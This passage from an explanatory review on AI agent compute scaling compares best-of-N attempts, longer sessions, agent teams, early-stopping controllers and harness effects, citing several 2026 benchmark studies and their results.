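| Team of two agents, 6 hours each | 12 | 57.4 |
| Better of two separate agents, 6 hours each | 12 | 57.6 |

Doubling the session length added 0.7 points, while using two agents that shared notes on a forum added 5.4. The last row shows that sharing notes contributed nothing with a team this small, so the whole gain came from the second attempt. The six-hour scores come from agents halfway through a 12-hour session, and agents told they had only six hours might have paced themselves differently.

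### When a costlier attempt pays

Best-of-N sampling works for whole sessions just as it does for answers to single questions. Wang and colleagues use a simple model of it to decide between cheap and costly attempts. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N attempts is

μ + σ · a_N,

where a_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0 for one draw, 0.56 for two, 1.54 for ten, 1.87 for twenty and 2.51 for a hundred. For the six-hour agents, with σ about 10.5, the formula predicts 52.0 + 0.56 × 10.5, or 57.9, for the better of two. The measured value was 57.6.

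Now suppose a budget B buys B attempts of a cheap kind, or B/c attempts of a kind that costs c times as much. The costly kind wins when

μ₂ + σ₂ · a_(B/c) > μ₁ + σ₁ · a_B.

When only the best attempt counts, a higher mean raises the expected best score by the same amount, while having fewer attempts lowers it by a small amount that shrinks as the budget grows. If two kinds of attempt have the same standard deviation σ but one uses ten times the compute, its mean must be 1.30σ higher to match the other's expected best score at a budget of 20 smaller attempts, 0.97σ higher at 100 and 0.73σ higher at 1,000. Doubling the session length raised the mean by 0.7 points, but at a budget of 20 six-hour sessions it would have had to raise it by about 3.4 points to match the shorter sessions.

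The rule also applies to a larger model. If the budget covers 100 runs of the small model, a model that costs ten times as much per run is the better choice if its average score is about one standard deviation higher. A larger budget reduces the lead it needs, much as bigger budgets per move favored larger networks in Connect Four and chess. The lead it needs also depends on how much its scores vary, because a model that gets nearly the same score every time gains little from further runs.

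Wang and colleagues tested the rule on 12 tasks, comparing attempts by a team of ten agents with attempts by a single agent. Teams scored higher on average on every task. When each approach used 100 agents in total, the best of ten teams beat the best of 100 single agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and the rule predicted the right winner on 9. The rule goes wrong when scores are far from a bell curve, for example when many runs fail outright or cluster just below a ceiling.

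On the four tasks where it was tried, a single team of 100 agents scored lower than a team of 64, and ten teams of ten beat it by 8% to 30%. The forum spreads a good solution quickly, but it also draws a large team towards one approach, and a single team is only one independent attempt. These comparisons match agent-hours, but members of a team used 1.0 to 2.2 times as many tokens as separate agents, so the teams' lead over separate agents would be smaller at equal FLOPs.

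### Tasks that reward a long session

*Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite for session length. Its benchmark has 25 tasks in which agents speed up the software that trains and runs AI models. The tasks range from single computations, such as matrix multiplication, through components to complete training or serving systems. For six tasks, the paper compared one session of 12 or 24 hours with the best of two or four shorter sessions that together used the same GPU hours. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

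The long session scored higher than the best of four short sessions in 9 of the 12 comparisons. The table shows the best short session's score as a percentage of the long session's.

| Kind of task | Best of four short sessions | Share of the time budget needed to reach 90% of the final score (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Single computation | 102.6% | 24.6% |
| Component | 96.9% | 11.5% |
| Complete system | 77.3% | 40.8% |

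The last column comes from all 150 sessions that Hu and colleagues ran with six models. It helps explain the result for complete systems, where a session a quarter as long usually ends before the agent has found most of its improvement, so the best of four short sessions is still unfinished work. It doesn't fully explain the result for components, where agents made most of their progress very early but four short sessions still did slightly worse than one long session.

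The results also depended on the model. GPT-6 Astra did better with one long session on all six tasks, while Claude did better with short ones on three. Each comparison has only one long session and a few short ones, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The comparisons also match only the GPU hours the agents used to develop and test their code, not the compute used to run the language models on their developers' servers.

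Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, offer an explanation for why longer runs and more attempts aren't interchangeable. Averaged over many tasks, agents' success rates rise linearly with the logarithm of the tokens allowed in one run. On any single task, however, the number of tokens an agent needs varies little from run to run. An agent that usually needs a million tokens will almost never succeed with 100,000, so ten runs of 100,000 can't replace one of a million. Once the limit is well above what the task needs, more tokens add little and a second attempt is the better use of compute.

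### Why long sessions slow down

*Humans Still Beat Agents in the Long Horizon* (Mang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives how much an agent would gain from repeated independent attempts, as a baseline for judging long sessions. Independent attempts behave like the toy game in Jones's Hex study, in which the highest random draw wins, so Elo rises by about 120 points each time the number of attempts doubles. An agent whose Elo rises more slowly than this during a long session would do better to start over.

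The test was applied to a 2022 programming contest that ran for two weeks and has no known best solution. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each had five 24-hour sessions, in which they could submit programs, see their scores and revise. Both improved quickly in the first hours, but by the end of the day they had fallen below the line for repeated attempts. The best human contestants improved more slowly at first, then rose faster than the line over the following days and overtook the agents by a wide margin. The evidence covers only one contest and two models, both since replaced by newer ones.

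Part of the slowdown comes from agents stopping early. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, analysed 665 sessions on AutoLab, a set of research-engineering tasks, and 1,517 on FrontierSWE, a set of software tasks. On AutoLab, 66% of sessions ended because the agent chose to stop, at a median of 32% of the time allowed. It usually stopped just after submitting work, whether or not that work had improved its score. Early endings account for 28% of the late flattening in AutoLab's curve of score against time, and the other 72% comes from slower progress among agents still working.

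Restarting the agent whenever it quit, within the original time limit, raised the average score (out of 100) by 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE. The gain came from time the first session had left unused, so these agents did more computation than agents that ran only once. Cutting off a session that was still working and giving its time to a new one lowered the score by 5.8 points on AutoLab and 5.1 on FrontierSWE.

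An agent that has gone a long time without improvement is not necessarily a good candidate for a restart, because it can still make large gains. Zheng and colleagues compared sessions of the same model on the same task at the same moment. Sessions that had gone a long time without improvement were less likely to improve in the next stretch of time, clearly so on FrontierSWE, but their next improvement was no smaller. Its size depended on how far the session's best score was below the level that other sessions reach. In one case, two sessions of the same model had both gone about 10% of the time budget without progress. The one with a score of 65 later gained 22.7 points, and the one with 91 gained 1.0.

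Continuing for another step is worthwhile if

(chance of an improvement) × (its expected size) > cost of the step.

A rule that stops stalled sessions ignores how much each session could still gain, so it also ends sessions that are far behind. Zheng and colleagues built a controller that uses the remaining room for improvement and the elapsed time to estimate the value of continuing. Using half the time budget on average, it scored 5.9 points higher on AutoLab and 5.4 higher on FrontierSWE than the best of the simpler rules at equal agent time. It needs other models' scores on the same task, which are available for a benchmark but not for a new task.

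Sessions also differ in whether the agent may stop early. In Infrathon, the system prompted agents that tried to finish early to continue, and 135 of the 150 sessions improved in their second half. Among those that already had a positive score at halfway, the median gain was only 3%, but 33 sessions gained more than 10%. This is another reason long sessions look better in Infrathon than in benchmarks that let the agent quit.

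### Why commercial models rarely settle the question

Wang and colleagues compared their Qwen teams with OpenAI's more expensive GPT-5.6 Sol on completing formal mathematical proofs. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent beat one Qwen team of ten, but eight Qwen teams scored 52.0 points, against 47.9 for five GPT-5.6 Sol agents at the same total price. GPT-5.6 Sol scored high but varied little between runs, so further runs added little, as expected from the rule for costly attempts.

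The Qwen teams won four of the eight tasks with enough runs when Wang and colleagues calculated their cost from their share of GPU time. With list prices per token instead, the best Qwen configuration matched or beat GPT-5.6 Sol on six. The agents and their scores were the same under both accounting methods.

The ratio of FLOPs can't be calculated from either price. At list prices, GPT-5.6 Sol costs 16 times as much as the Qwen model per input token but 8 times as much per output token, so the cost ratio depends on how much an agent reads and writes. A price also includes the provider's margin and varies with hardware and load. Converting tokens into FLOPs requires the number of parameters active per token, which OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish for these models. It also requires the number of tokens, some of which may be hidden reasoning, and Hu and colleagues could count only the visible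 output.

Even if model sizes were known, comparing models of different ages would mix the effect of size with progress in training, as with the old and new Go networks. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (Moghe and Chin, 2026) lists systems that solve ARC puzzles by searching with a commercial model. One researcher's 2024 system, built on Claude Sonnet 3.5, solved 53.6% at about $29 per puzzle. The same researcher's 2025 system used Grok-4 and solved 79.6% at $8.42 per puzzle. Both the model and the search method changed, so the higher score and lower price don't measure the effect of either size or search. Moghe and Chin's own agent, built on the open model DeepSeek V3.2, solved 67.25% at $0.62 per puzzle, and they treat the other systems as context, not as matched baselines.

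The harness can matter more than extra test-time compute or a larger model. It is the software around the model that supplies tools, manages the history and decides when a session ends. In official WeaveBench results that Ma and colleagues reproduce, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 41.2% of tasks in Anthropic's Claude Code and 13.2% in OpenAI's Codex CLI. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 14.9% in Claude Code and 35.1% in Codex CLI. Either model can look far better than the other, depending on the harness.
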